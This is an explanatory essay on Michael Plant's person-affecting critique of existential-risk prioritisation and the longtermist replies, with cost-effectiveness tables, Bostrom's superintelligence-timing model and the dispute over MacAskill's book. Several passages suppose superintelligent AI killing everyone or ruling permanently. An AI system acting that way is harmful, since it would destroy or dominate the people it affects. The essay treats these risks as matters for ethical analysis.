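# Longtermist replies to Michael Plant's critique of existential-risk prioritisation

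## What Michael Plant argued

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. Some of its best-known members accept longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better should be among our main moral priorities today, and many of them give top priority to reducing existential risk. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of the future's value, such as lasting tyranny. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that humanity dies out.

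Michael Plant disputes that ranking from inside the movement. He is a Research Fellow at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre and a former research assistant to the philosopher Peter Singer. In 2019 he founded the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for cost-effective ways to raise global happiness. A profile in *Prospect* describes him as "an old-fashioned utilitarian", and like the movement he favours adding up consequences, but he disagrees with it about whose wellbeing to count. He has argued this in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and in a doctoral thesis. His Happier Lives Institute page also lists a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and a co-written paper on bargaining under moral uncertainty.

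### The case for putting extinction first

The argument Plant opposes goes back to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. In his Oxford thesis, *Doing Good Badly?*, Plant (2019) presents a later version by Nick Beckstead. Beckstead argues that humanity's future is astronomically large in both expected size and expected value, so making the best of our long-term potential matters most. He adds that some available actions would reduce existential risk by amounts that are not ridiculously small. He concludes that which actions are best depends primarily on how they affect existential risk. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, could hold 10^23 people, and that about 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second we delay settling it.

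Plant then works through an example with much more conservative assumptions. In it, humanity lasts only another 100,000 years, with seven billion people a century, which makes seven trillion lives. The chance of extinction is 1% this century, spread evenly over the years, and zero afterwards. Spending $1 billion a year on something like asteroid defence would reduce that 1% to 0.99%. Plant concludes that $1 billion creates 70 million lives in expectation, so $10,000 creates 700. The same amount would save about two young children through the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets.

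The figure of 70 million looks ten times too high. These assumptions put one year's risk at 0.0001. A hundredth of that is one in a million, and a millionth of seven trillion is seven million. Existential-risk work then beats bed nets by about 35 to one, not by the 300 or more that Plant gives. This apparent error barely affects the argument, because a longer future would make up the difference many times over. The essay *It's Good To Create Happy People* cites an estimate by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, one of Plant's thesis supervisors, that each dollar spent reducing existential risk adds ten billion people to the expected future population.

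But no number of future people helps the argument unless a happy life that never begins is a loss.

### Whose happiness counts

The Total View holds that an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so adding happy lives makes it better. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) gives an example. Lucia and Leo never meet, so Linda, the happy daughter they would have had, never exists. On the Total View, leaving aside effects on anyone else, the world is worse by the amount of wellbeing Linda's life would have contained.

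Many people feel that Lucia and Leo gave up nothing of moral value by catching different trains. This reflects the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a happy person to the world is morally neutral. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up in 1973 by saying that morality favours making people happy but is "neutral about making happy people". A person-affecting view is any view on which creating happy people is not in itself good, usually because an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

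Such views differ over who counts. On presentism, only people alive now count, so a vaccine that will help nobody until 2150 is worth nothing today. On necessitarianism, only necessary people count, meaning those who will exist whichever option we choose. People who will exist only on some options are called contingent people. On this view, a couple deciding whether to have a third child should consider the two they already have, but not the third child's happiness.

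In theory, necessitarianism leaves plenty of room for concern about future generations, but the non-identity problem removes most of it. Our choices change who later comes to exist, so a worse future may be worse for no particular person. If a government buries toxic waste that leaks in two hundred years, the people it poisons would probably never have existed without that policy, because it altered who met whom and when. The philosopher Derek Parfit invited doubters to ask how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Plant finds this convincing, and infers that on necessitarianism we should in practice care mainly about people alive today. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit opposed that conclusion but allowed that person-affecting principles "are not obviously mistaken", since we may doubt that anything can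 be bad if it is bad for no one.

Plant mentions a way round this in a footnote. A necessitarian could count future people *de dicto*, meaning whoever they turn out to be, and so want their lives to go well without seeing any value in there being future people. On this version, existential-risk work that prevented a lasting tyranny would matter for the sake of later generations, but work that prevented extinction would not. Plant sets this version aside for simplicity and works with the stricter one.

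Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, reports that every existing theory in the field faces objections that are at least at first sight serious. This is because, as impossibility theorems show, no theory can satisfy all of certain short lists of compelling conditions. Plant's own commitment is correspondingly mild. In *Cause profile* (2018), a post arguing that effective altruists had overlooked mental illness, he said only that he tends to think person-affecting views are "the least-bad of the options".

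### Two premises and the Eiffel Tower

A reader of that post asked why, pointing out that people who favour the Total View would not be moved by the case for mental health so far as it rested on a person-affecting view. Plant gave what he called about the quickest answer he could. It has two premises, both of which he said he finds "highly plausible":

1. An outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone.
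2. For any person, non-existence is neither better than, nor worse than, nor equally as good as, existence.

Plant supports the second premise by arguing that a comparison needs two things to compare. For existence to be better for Linda than non-existence, she would need some level of wellbeing in both outcomes, but in one of them she does not exist. By analogy, Plant argues that it is confused to say the Eiffel Tower is taller than nothing, because "nothing" has no height, which is different from having a height of zero. From the two premises he concludes, without defending the inference, that creating new lives is not comparable in value with not creating them.

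A defender of the Total View can accept the Eiffel Tower example and grant that existing would not have been better *for Linda*, but still think that her existence would have made the world better because the world would have contained more happiness. This means rejecting the first premise. Plant supports that premise with an idea of Narveson's, which he quotes in Parfit's wording. The idea is that happiness is good because it is good for people, and that the happiness in people's lives does not make it good that they exist. Anyone who finds this obvious already accepts most of what Plant needs for his conclusion, and it is hard to see what would persuade someone who does not.

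The argument also has a consequence that most people would not want, because its two premises apply to miserable lives as well as happy ones. If existence cannot be worse for someone than non-existence, then creating a child who will suffer from birth to death is not worse for that child and so, effects on others aside, does not make the outcome worse. Plant does not address this in his comment. In his thesis, he observes that most people drawn to person-affecting views prefer an asymmetric version, on which miserable lives count against an outcome but happy ones do not count in its favour. The two premises on their own support only the symmetric version, on which neither counts.

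### Murder, and how bad it is to die

Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would make murder harmless, because once the victim is dead there is nobody whose condition we can compare with the living person's. Yet most people think the effect on the victim is a large part of why murder is wrong. It would be strange to say that killing your only companion on a desert island is fine if there is no hope of rescue, no shortage of food and no side effect on you.

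Plant replied that whose wellbeing matters is a separate question from how bad death is for those people. A person-affecting view answers only the first, so one can hold that creating people is neither good nor bad and also that it is bad when existing people die early. This seems right as a defence of the two premises. The murder victim exists in both outcomes, so we can compare their shorter life with their longer one, which we cannot do for Linda.

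As for the second question, Plant's thesis works with three answers:

- Deprivationism is the view that death is bad because of the good life it takes away. It is worse for a 20-year-old to die than a 60-year-old, by exactly the difference in the wellbeing they lose.
- On the time-relative interest account, the badness of death depends partly on how strongly the person is psychologically connected to their later self. A newborn has more years to lose than a 20-year-old but shares few memories, preferences or traits with the adult it would become, so the 20-year-old's death may be worse.
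- Epicureanism about death, named after the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is the view that death is not bad for the person who dies. Dying may hurt and friends may grieve, but a longer life is not better for the one who lives it.

Plant told the commenter that he also finds Epicureanism "rather plausible", though he could have answered with deprivationism alone. He admitted that this makes him something of a "moral hipster", and he accepted that death, by murder or otherwise, is not bad for the person who dies. He therefore explained the wrongness of murder differently. We think it just as wrong to kill someone with a month to live as someone with ten years, which suggests to him that our intuition concerns a duty not to kill rather than the value of what the victim loses.

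A duty not to kill handles the ordinary case better than one might expect. It does less well with the commenter's variation, in which the killer on the island miraculously gets the chance to bring the victim back to life, because it gives the killer no obvious reason to take that chance. Plant responded only to the suggestion that the victim's earlier wishes might provide a reason. He finds it very implausible that we can benefit the dead by doing what they wanted.

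A person-affecting view and Epicureanism together remove most of the case against extinction. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Epicureans hold that death is not bad for the person who dies, so killing everyone now alive would not be bad for them. The remaining harms are the fear and pain of the event, and some grief among people who would soon die themselves. If both views are right, a sudden and painless extinction would be bad for nobody. A deprivationist who also holds a person-affecting view would disagree sharply, because every living person would lose the rest of their life.

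Plant did not draw this conclusion in the exchange, and his later claim is weaker. In a subsequent forum comment, he wrote that accepting the intuition of neutrality "would reduce/remove the good" of preventing existential risks so that many happy generations can exist. He added that this weakens the case for longtermism but does not show that there is no case for it.

### From the theories to the causes

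Plant is even more guarded in his thesis. He describes it as having the flavour "if X were true, then the surprising result is Y", and he does not argue for any particular X. He says in the introduction that he thinks the practical priority is to make people happy rather than to make happy people, but the chapters do not depend on this view.

In the third chapter, Plant asks whether saving children's lives is the most good a donor can do. For the most part, he considers only the value to the child, and he examines the question under four combinations of views.

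| Who counts | Account of death | What Plant finds |
|---|---|---|
| All possible people (Total View) | Deprivationism | Reducing existential risk looks far more cost-effective than saving children |
| Person-affecting view | Deprivationism | Saving children beats reducing extinction risk, but helping animals may do better still |
| Person-affecting view | Time-relative interest account | No verdict until someone settles how far to discount the deaths of the very young |
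| Person-affecting view | Epicureanism | Treating mental illness beats saving children |

In the last row, the main reason left for saving a child is to spare the family grief. Plant estimates that $1,000 spent this way raises one person's life satisfaction by roughly one point, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year. His estimate for StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in low-income countries, is 7.4 points. Together, the two views he finds plausible therefore favour the cause he has done most to promote.

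Carl Shulman's *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a longtermist reply, quotes Plant as saying in this chapter that "the well-being of future entities, human or non-human, does not count". In the thesis, Plant is discussing what a *symmetric* person-affecting view would imply about farm animals. Broiler chickens live about seven weeks, so a successful campaign against factory farming would help future chickens rather than those alive today. On the symmetric view, those future chickens do not count, whereas dogs and cats already in shelters do. Plant estimates that $3,500 given to shelters might buy 196 years of animal life, compared with 60 years of human life for $4,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation. He concedes that the case may be hypothetical, since the shelters whose websites he checked said they did not put animals down.

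Plant is better read here as tracing the implications of one view than as arguing for a focus on creatures already alive, which is how Shulman presents him. Shulman's reading is understandable, though, because the two premises from 2018 lead to that same view.

The choice between symmetric and asymmetric versions matters for human extinction too. Plant points out that if we count every miserable future life and no happy one, the long-term future is as important as it is on the Total View, though the aim is now to reduce misery. If happy lives can instead cancel out miserable ones, and the future will be good on balance whatever we do, the additional lives do not affect the decision and attention returns to the present. Plant takes no stand on what the future will be like, so he is not claiming that every person-affecting view favours the near term.

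In the mental health post, Plant grants that someone who holds such a view could still make existential risk their top priority because of the danger to people alive now. His thesis tests that idea against the only estimate he knew of, by Gregory Lewis in 2018, which put the cost of reducing extinction risk at $9,200 for each year of life saved among the living. Plant's figure for the Against Malaria Foundation is $75, and he judges saving children "obviously better". Lewis's estimate assumes a 1% chance of extinction this century and that $1 billion a year would lower that chance by a hundredth. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater, or much cheaper to reduce, could agree with Plant about who counts and still conclude that reducing extinction risk is better.

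## The reply that extinction would kill people alive today

A plague that ended humanity would kill about eight billion people who already exist. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still want to prevent that. Effective altruists had made this point to Plant before he wrote his post on mental illness.

### A calculation in the comments

Plant (2017), in *Intuition Jousting*, complained that effective altruists keep attacking each other's basic moral intuitions after they have run out of arguments. His example was the dispute over future people. Some find it obvious that future lives have value and that reducing existential risk should come first, while others find it just as obvious that creating people does no good and that relieving present suffering should take priority.

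The first commenter thought this was an odd way to frame the dispute. As far as the commenter knew, almost everyone working on existential risk considers it "a serious concern in our lifetimes", so the case for their work does not depend on whether it is good to create people. This answers Plant directly, although the comment was an aside on a post about manners.

Another participant, apparently MacAskill (someone later calls him "Will"), agreed about the timing but wrote that if you care only about beings alive today, reducing these risks is unlikely to be the best use of your money. A third, apparently Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours (another commenter credits "Rob W"), replied with an example in which AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and an extra $1 billion of safety research would cut that chance to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, the money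 would save eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each. He put the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at $3,000 to $7,000 or more.

Wiblin said he was probably not quite as optimistic as this, though he still preferred AI to poverty as a cause for helping the present generation. He gave no evidence that a billion dollars would cut the risk by a hundredth, and it is hard to know what such evidence would look like. But the research could be 24 times less effective and still match bed nets at $3,000 a life.

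MacAskill replied that campaigns against factory farming might do even better over the next 50 years, at around $30 for the equivalent of a human life saved. Shulman pointed out that these campaigns don't help any chicken now alive, because they change the conditions into which later chickens are born. Anyone who supports them on those grounds is therefore counting future beings as well as present ones. MacAskill conceded that he had switched from "beings alive today" to "the next 50 years" without noticing.

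In the same thread, someone (apparently Plant) noted that all this assumes deprivationism, and that an Epicurean who counts only people alive today would work on mental illness or chronic pain instead.

### Lewis's estimate

A year later, Lewis (2018) made a more careful attempt in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He was arguing against the common view that existential-risk work matters only if the Total View is true, not against Plant in particular.

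Lewis used a world population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion years of life. He used the same risk assumptions as Plant's asteroid example, in which spending $1 billion a year would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0.99%. One year's spending therefore reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves an expected 247,000 years of life at about $4,000 each.

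Yet Lewis reports a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The difference almost certainly comes from how he averaged. He entered ranges instead of single figures, such as 0.5% to 2% for the proportional cut in risk. On average the billion dollars then saves about 330,000 years of life, at roughly $3,000 each. But $9,200 is the average of the costs across all the possible cases, and the cases where the money achieves very little raise that average because their cost per year is huge. Suppose the money is equally likely to save 100,000 years or 560,000. It saves 330,000 on average, at $3,000 each, but the two possible costs are $10,000 and about $1,800, which average $5,900.

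A donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible, in expectation, should use the $3,000 figure. Plant's thesis instead compared the $9,200 figure with $75 for bed nets, a gap of more than 120 to one. Using $3,000 reduces the gap to about 40 to one, but bed nets are still far more cost-effective on Lewis's assumptions.

Lewis concluded that existential-risk work is cost-effective on a person-affecting view, but probably not the most cost-effective option. It compares well with the extra healthcare that rich countries pay for, but badly with the best global health charities. He added that we should be suspicious if the same cause ranked first whatever view of population ethics we started from.

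Wiblin's $125 a life is about $4 per year of life, a thousandth of the cost in the simple version of Lewis's calculation. The whole difference comes from how much risk they assume a billion dollars would remove. Wiblin started with a risk ten times higher. He also assumed that a single payment would cut the risk for the whole period, whereas Lewis assumed that someone must pay again every year. The table applies Lewis's 247 billion years of life to several combinations of these assumptions.

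| Risk of extinction | How long $1 billion keeps the risk a hundredth lower | Chance of extinction averted | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% over a century | One year | 1 in 1,000,000 | about $4,000 |
| 1% over a century | The whole century | 1 in 10,000 | about $40 |
| 10% over a decade | One year | 1 in 10,000 | about $40 |
| 10% over 50 years | The whole 50 years | 1 in 1,000 | about $4 |

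The lower three rows beat Plant's $75, although the second and fourth are too generous if we count only people alive today, since many of them will die of other causes before the period ends. To match bed nets, spending a billion dollars has to reduce the probability of extinction by roughly 1 in 18,500. Doubling or halving the cost of saving a life with bed nets would matter little compared with the gaps between the rows.

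How long the benefit lasts deserved more attention. A method for making AI systems safe might protect people for decades after someone pays for it, while a team watching for new diseases protects them only as long as it has a budget. Two commenters on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* thought Lewis's 1% was too low, and one preferred 5% by 2100. The philosopher John Halstead argued that work against extinction also prevents much more likely disasters that would kill, for example, a hundred million people. He would not have been surprised if counting these disasters raised the value tenfold.

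Views about the level of risk now vary widely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill everyone. Agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares would not justify simply putting 95% into Lewis's model. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and if nothing less would work, another billion dollars of safety research might remove much less than a hundredth of the risk.

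### Plant's objections

Plant welcomed the estimate and said he worried about people who reject the theory behind a cause and then dismiss the cause. But he thought Lewis had made the result look better than a person-affecting view allows.

Plant first objected that Lewis's figure covers only money spent now to reduce this year's risk. The same spending in ten years' time would do less for people alive today, because they would have fewer years left to lose. He estimated that saving a year of life would then cost $12,000, up from about $9,000. On the Total View, the cost would stay the same. He argued that counting necessary people instead of present people does not avoid this problem, because telling people about an extinction project is enough to change who is later born.

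Lewis had already said in the post that such views imply "a fairly short time horizon", so he and Plant hardly disagreed. Plant also suggested that the figure would improve if advances against ageing let people now alive reach 200, because they would then have about five times as many years to lose.

Plant's next objection drew on the time-relative interest account. He said that most people with person-affecting views accept this account, though nobody should. On this account, a 20-year-old has only a weak psychological connection to the 80-year-old she will become, so her later years count for less in judging how bad her death would be now. If our psychology changed completely every ten years, the account would give us no reason to care what happened to us after that.

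Lewis doubted that the discount would be so steep, because most people feel they are much the same person from about the age of 15. He accepted that if he was wrong, the value might fall about tenfold and existential-risk work would probably stop being cost-effective. Plant guessed that the philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose version of the account he had in mind, would discount by something like 2% a year. That rate is far too low to reduce the value tenfold. It makes 32.5 future years count as about 24, which raises the cost by around a third.

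Another commenter noticed that the objection also applies to bed nets, probably more strongly, because they mostly save young children. Plant agreed and said the account favours improving lives over saving them. It therefore supports his case for treating mental illness, but not the claim that saving children is better than preventing extinction.

Epicureanism weakens Lewis's argument much more. When a commenter pointed this out, Plant agreed. He said that for anyone who combines Epicureanism with a person-affecting view, as he was inclined to, the only reason to reduce existential risk is to spare living people suffering. He thought this "basically pretty obvious". Lewis had acknowledged in his post that people who reject deprivationism might discount the benefits he counted.

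So the reply from present lives works against a person-affecting view but has little force against the pair of views Plant actually finds plausible.

### Immortals, aliens and copies

In a 2019 essay, Shulman names Plant and disputes a different step in Plant's reasoning, the claim that necessary people are, for practical purposes, the people alive today. He argues that there is a reasonable chance of astronomically many necessary people, or of necessary people with astronomically long lives, and that even a small chance would dominate the expected value.

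The most familiar possibility is life extension. Shulman quotes Bostrom's 2003 paper, which considers what follows if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the resources of other stars. They might live for what feels like billions of years, with minds much larger than ours. On a deprivationist view, extinction would deprive them of all that.

The strength of this reply depends on how long people alive today could live. Bostrom's newer paper uses a figure of 1,400 years, the life expectancy we would have if we kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. A 1% chance of living that long adds only about 14 years to a person's expected remaining life. The benefit to people alive today would outweigh every other consideration only if they could live for billions of years, and a person-affecting view would then face the same worry as longtermism about letting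 small chances of enormous benefits decide everything.

Life extension also changes the comparison with bed nets less than one might expect. A child saved from malaria today could live to receive the same treatments, perhaps with a better chance than most because she is young, so the possibility makes both causes more valuable. It does strengthen the case for reducing extinction risk over treating mental illness, Plant's preferred cause, because the benefits he counts there last a few years. But if we apply the 2% discount that McMahan supposes, even an endless life is worth no more than 50 ordinary years, which rules out the astronomical numbers.

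Shulman's second possibility is that aliens in a distant galaxy might live long enough for our descendants to reach them and improve their lives. Our influence cannot travel faster than light, so any aliens there will exist whatever we choose, at least until that influence arrives and begins to alter who is born next. Our descendants would be contingent people, so their own happiness would not count, but the benefits they brought to these aliens would. Shulman acknowledges that the stakes are lower than on the Total View, since most of the beings affected would still be contingent.

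The last possibility is fission, in which one person becomes two. Future technology might copy a mind, and some philosophers hold that both copies existed all along, sharing one body. If they are right, the copies are necessary people and today's population could be arbitrarily large. Other philosophers think fission ends the original person's life, in which case fission makes little difference to the argument.

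Epicureans deny that death is bad, so the prospect of longer lives gives them no reason to prevent extinction. Neither does the prospect of being copied, if being copied is a way of living on. But Epicureans still care how well people's lives go while they last, and a lasting tyranny would be much worse if its victims lived for a thousand years. Life extension therefore gives even Epicureans a reason to care about existential risks other than extinction.

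Only the aliens give us a reason to prevent extinction as well. If humanity dies out, nobody from Earth will ever relieve their suffering. It is very hard to say how much weight this reason deserves, because we do not know whether the aliens exist, whether our descendants could reach them in time, or whether the aliens would benefit if they did.

### In a hurry for superintelligence

Concern for people alive today can also be a reason to take risks. In a 2026 paper not written with Plant in mind, Bostrom asks when we should launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people matter. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure ageing and most disease.

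His simplest model offers two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it they have 1,400, unless the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

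The 97% is less alarming than it looks, because hardly anyone proposes never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger, and under most of his assumptions the answer is a few years at most. The longest delays come when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the danger is extreme and safety research achieves nothing, we should never launch.

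The recommended wait is longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they are unwilling to risk the years they already have for a chance of many more. It is also longer if ordinary medicine looks likely to slow ageing soon, since more of us could then survive the wait. In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after the technology is ready, when researchers can study the real system. Bostrom then often recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

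One of his simplifications biases the model against delay. It gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die during a year's delay. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile in the simple version of the model only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. At the actual death rate, a reduction of a little over half a point would be enough.

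In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to the whole approach of counting only people's own future wellbeing. He argues that it misdescribes what people want, because most care about future generations and would not accept a large chance of human extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says Bostrom does not discuss consent. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has left out important factors, including a planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk. Haggstrom sees this warning as a way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

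An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is a problem for longtermists who appeal to present lives, because the appeal gives people with person-affecting views a reason to fund safety research, but those people may still want to launch AGI while the risk is far higher than a longtermist would tolerate.

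Plant's combination of views leads to yet another conclusion. An Epicurean gains nothing from the extra centuries of life, which removes both Bostrom's main reason for haste and the main harm of failure. The chance remains that superintelligence would relieve pain and mental illness among people who will be alive anyway. Even a large risk of sudden, painless extinction would count for almost nothing against that. An Epicurean would instead have reason to fear outcomes in which people survive and suffer.

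## The 2023 review dispute and the appeal to strong longtermism

William MacAskill bases his case for longtermism on future people rather than people alive today. In *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book for general readers, he starts from three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. He calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial, but thinks taking them seriously would amount to a moral revolution.

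In his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) called the book joyful to read but found its case unpersuasive, and raised four concerns. Jack Malde, who blogs about economics and ethics, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Plant replied there. Neither MacAskill nor Greaves appears to have answered the review directly.

### Philosopherism

Plant first objects that MacAskill's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would infer "philosopherism", the view that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The same reasoning would make almost any group a priority. Plant says MacAskill needed to compare longtermism with rival priorities such as global poverty, but never did.

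Malde thought this might be a fair criticism of the book, though not of longtermism, and suspected MacAskill was being vague on purpose. Ideally, Malde would have every person on earth think about how to improve the far future, along with all philosophers and virtually all machine-learning researchers. When a reader objected that this might be counterproductive, he conceded that he may have been "a little extreme".

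Plant is right about the logic. His parody hides a difference in scale, because the future could contain vastly more people than there are philosophers today, but numbers don't establish a priority without some idea of how much good a given effort would do. The standard arguments supply one, but even they may not support as strong a conclusion as Malde wants. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney hold that those arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is true.

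### Would slavery have ended anyway?

MacAskill assesses the long-term value of a change by multiplying its significance (how good it is while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have happened anyway). Plant says no historical example in the book convincingly passes all three tests. The book's longest example is the abolition of slavery, which MacAskill thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists.

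Plant, who says he is no historian, finds this hard to believe, because many people seem to have had the same ideas about the rights of women, gay people and animals at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, he argues, that would be a magnificent achievement but little evidence that we can influence the world a million years from now. If nobody has done that before, we need some reason to think we can. Pointing to AI sounds to him like special pleading, especially as MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the "hinge of history", an unusually pivotal time.

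Malde complained that Plant had ignored MacAskill's evidence about abolition, but he was willing to give up the example. He argued that our situation differs from the past because some people now deliberately try to influence the far future, and because we have, or may soon have, technology that could destroy humanity. He added that if this century is not pivotal, longtermists can save their money for one that is.

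The point about technology is the better one, since extinction lasts without anyone having to maintain it. The book gives the example of large animals that early humans hunted to extinction. But someone with a person-affecting view does not regard the absence of future generations as a loss. They would have to look instead to changes in institutions or values, and Plant doubts that those changes last.

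### Priorities we already had

Plant also doubted that longtermism would revolutionise anything. MacAskill recommends work on AI, pandemics, wars and liberal institutions, all of which we already have reason to care about. GPT-4 came out between the book's publication and Plant's review, and this made advanced AI seem to him "a very present concern". He accepted that longtermism might give us more reason to work on these problems, but said it was neither necessary nor sufficient to make them priorities.

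Malde replied that a longtermist society would look very different from ours because schools would teach longtermism and governments would have departments for existential risk. That would be a revolution, but only for people who accept a much more demanding view than the book defends.

Longtermists who defend AI safety by appealing to people alive today strengthen Plant's case on this point, because the better that argument is, the less difference longtermism makes to whether AI safety should be a priority. They can still consistently say that both present and future people justify the work.

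### Angela, Bob and the landmines

Plant's most serious objection is to the premise that future people count. MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space. If a hiker drops glass and a child will later be cut by it, it makes no difference whether she is cut next week or in a century.

Plant accepts that time in itself is irrelevant. But he argues that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because their existence depends on our choices. He would count a particular person who is certain to exist later the same as a present person, but he finds it much less clear that hypothetical people count. He asks whether we can harm James Bond, though he admits that Bond is fictional rather than hypothetical.

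The non-identity problem also threatens the premise that we can make future lives go better. Suppose that because of some policy, Bob will exist instead of Angela. Never existing is not better for Angela, and Plant thinks existing is never better for a person than not existing, so the policy replaces one person with another without being better for either.

MacAskill can still say that the world is better if Bob is happier than Angela would have been, because he accepts the Total View. Plant complains that MacAskill defends this view in about four pages, although many philosophers reject it. They often reject it because of the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

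Malde doubted that "many" philosophers favour neutrality, since Plant had named only two. Malde's own list of opponents probably included the 28 philosophers who signed a statement on the repugnant conclusion with MacAskill. But according to Plant's review, the signatories agreed only that the conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory, which someone who accepts neutrality could also believe. Plant then named seven sympathetic philosophers and added that arguments matter more than polls.

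Malde's more important reply was that longtermism is compatible with neutrality. In the book, MacAskill says that someone who accepts neutrality might care much more about making the future good than about making it long. They could still work on aligning AI (getting it to do what we want), improve institutions, or try to stop an authoritarian state from using AI to control the world permanently.

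Plant had called neutrality "a severe challenge to longtermism". He later clarified, in reply to Malde, that neutrality only weakens the case for longtermism, though he still thought the challenge severe in practice. Malde thought this called only for some re-prioritisation among longtermists.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who opposes person-affecting views, is closer to Plant on how much these views matter for existential-risk spending. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, which Thornley posted as EJT (2024), says that if such views are true, effective altruists are probably spending "way too much time and money" on existential risk.

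Plant and Malde continued the argument in a thread about the Happier Lives Institute's research agenda, which said that person-affecting views would count against longtermism if true. Malde objected that plausible versions would still tell us to improve the lives of future people who will necessarily exist. Plant answered that, because of the non-identity problem, there are few such people, if any. Malde's alternatives to preventing extinction therefore face the same problem as Angela and Bob. Plant acknowledged that philosophers tend to treat this implication as a decisive reason to reject a view, but he suspected they had been "too quick".

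Malde asked Plant to imagine someone burying millions of landmines, set to explode in 200 years, purely to make people suffer. Like burying toxic waste, this changes who is later born, so the mines leave none of their victims worse off as long as the victims' lives are still worth living overall. On Plant's strict view, nothing seems bad about burying them. Malde doubted that anyone but a psychopath could accept that.

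Plant could have appealed to a duty not to kill, as he once did when discussing murder. Landmines kill people, so burying them would break that duty. But suppose someone else has buried them and we could cheaply dig them up today. A duty not to kill gives us no reason to do so, and since digging would change who is born, it would not save any particular person. Yet we surely ought to dig them up. Much longtermist work is more like digging up mines than refraining from burying them.

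Malde's own solution was to aim to improve the future, whoever is in it, rather than ask whether future lives go better for the people who live them. This amounts to rejecting Plant's premise that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and the landmine case is a good reason to reject it.

### The case for strong longtermism

The academic version of Malde's argument is *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), which predates Plant's review and so does not reply to it. The paper defends the thesis that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions today. It is now also a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

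In the 2021 version, the thesis has two parts. They apply to decisions such as how a society should spend its money or which career a person should choose:

1. Every option that is close to the best overall is close to the best for the far future.
2. Every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The far future here means everything from about 100 years onwards. Greaves and MacAskill use bed nets, at $4,000 per life saved, as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future. They compare this with the size of the future, which they estimate at no fewer than 10^24 beings in expectation. For sceptics, they also use lower estimates of 10^18 and, for a future confined to Earth, 10^14.

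They then look for effects that would not fade. The world might settle into one of several "persistent states", conditions that last an extremely long time once they begin, such as extinction or permanent rule by a superintelligent AI. If we can raise the chance of ending up in a better state, the benefit lasts as long as the state does.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore reduce the risk by at least one in 100,000, or one in a trillion per $100. The table shows how many lives, or the equivalent, they estimate $100 would add or save.

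| Use of $100 | If we expect 10^24 future beings | If we expect 10^18 | If we expect 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

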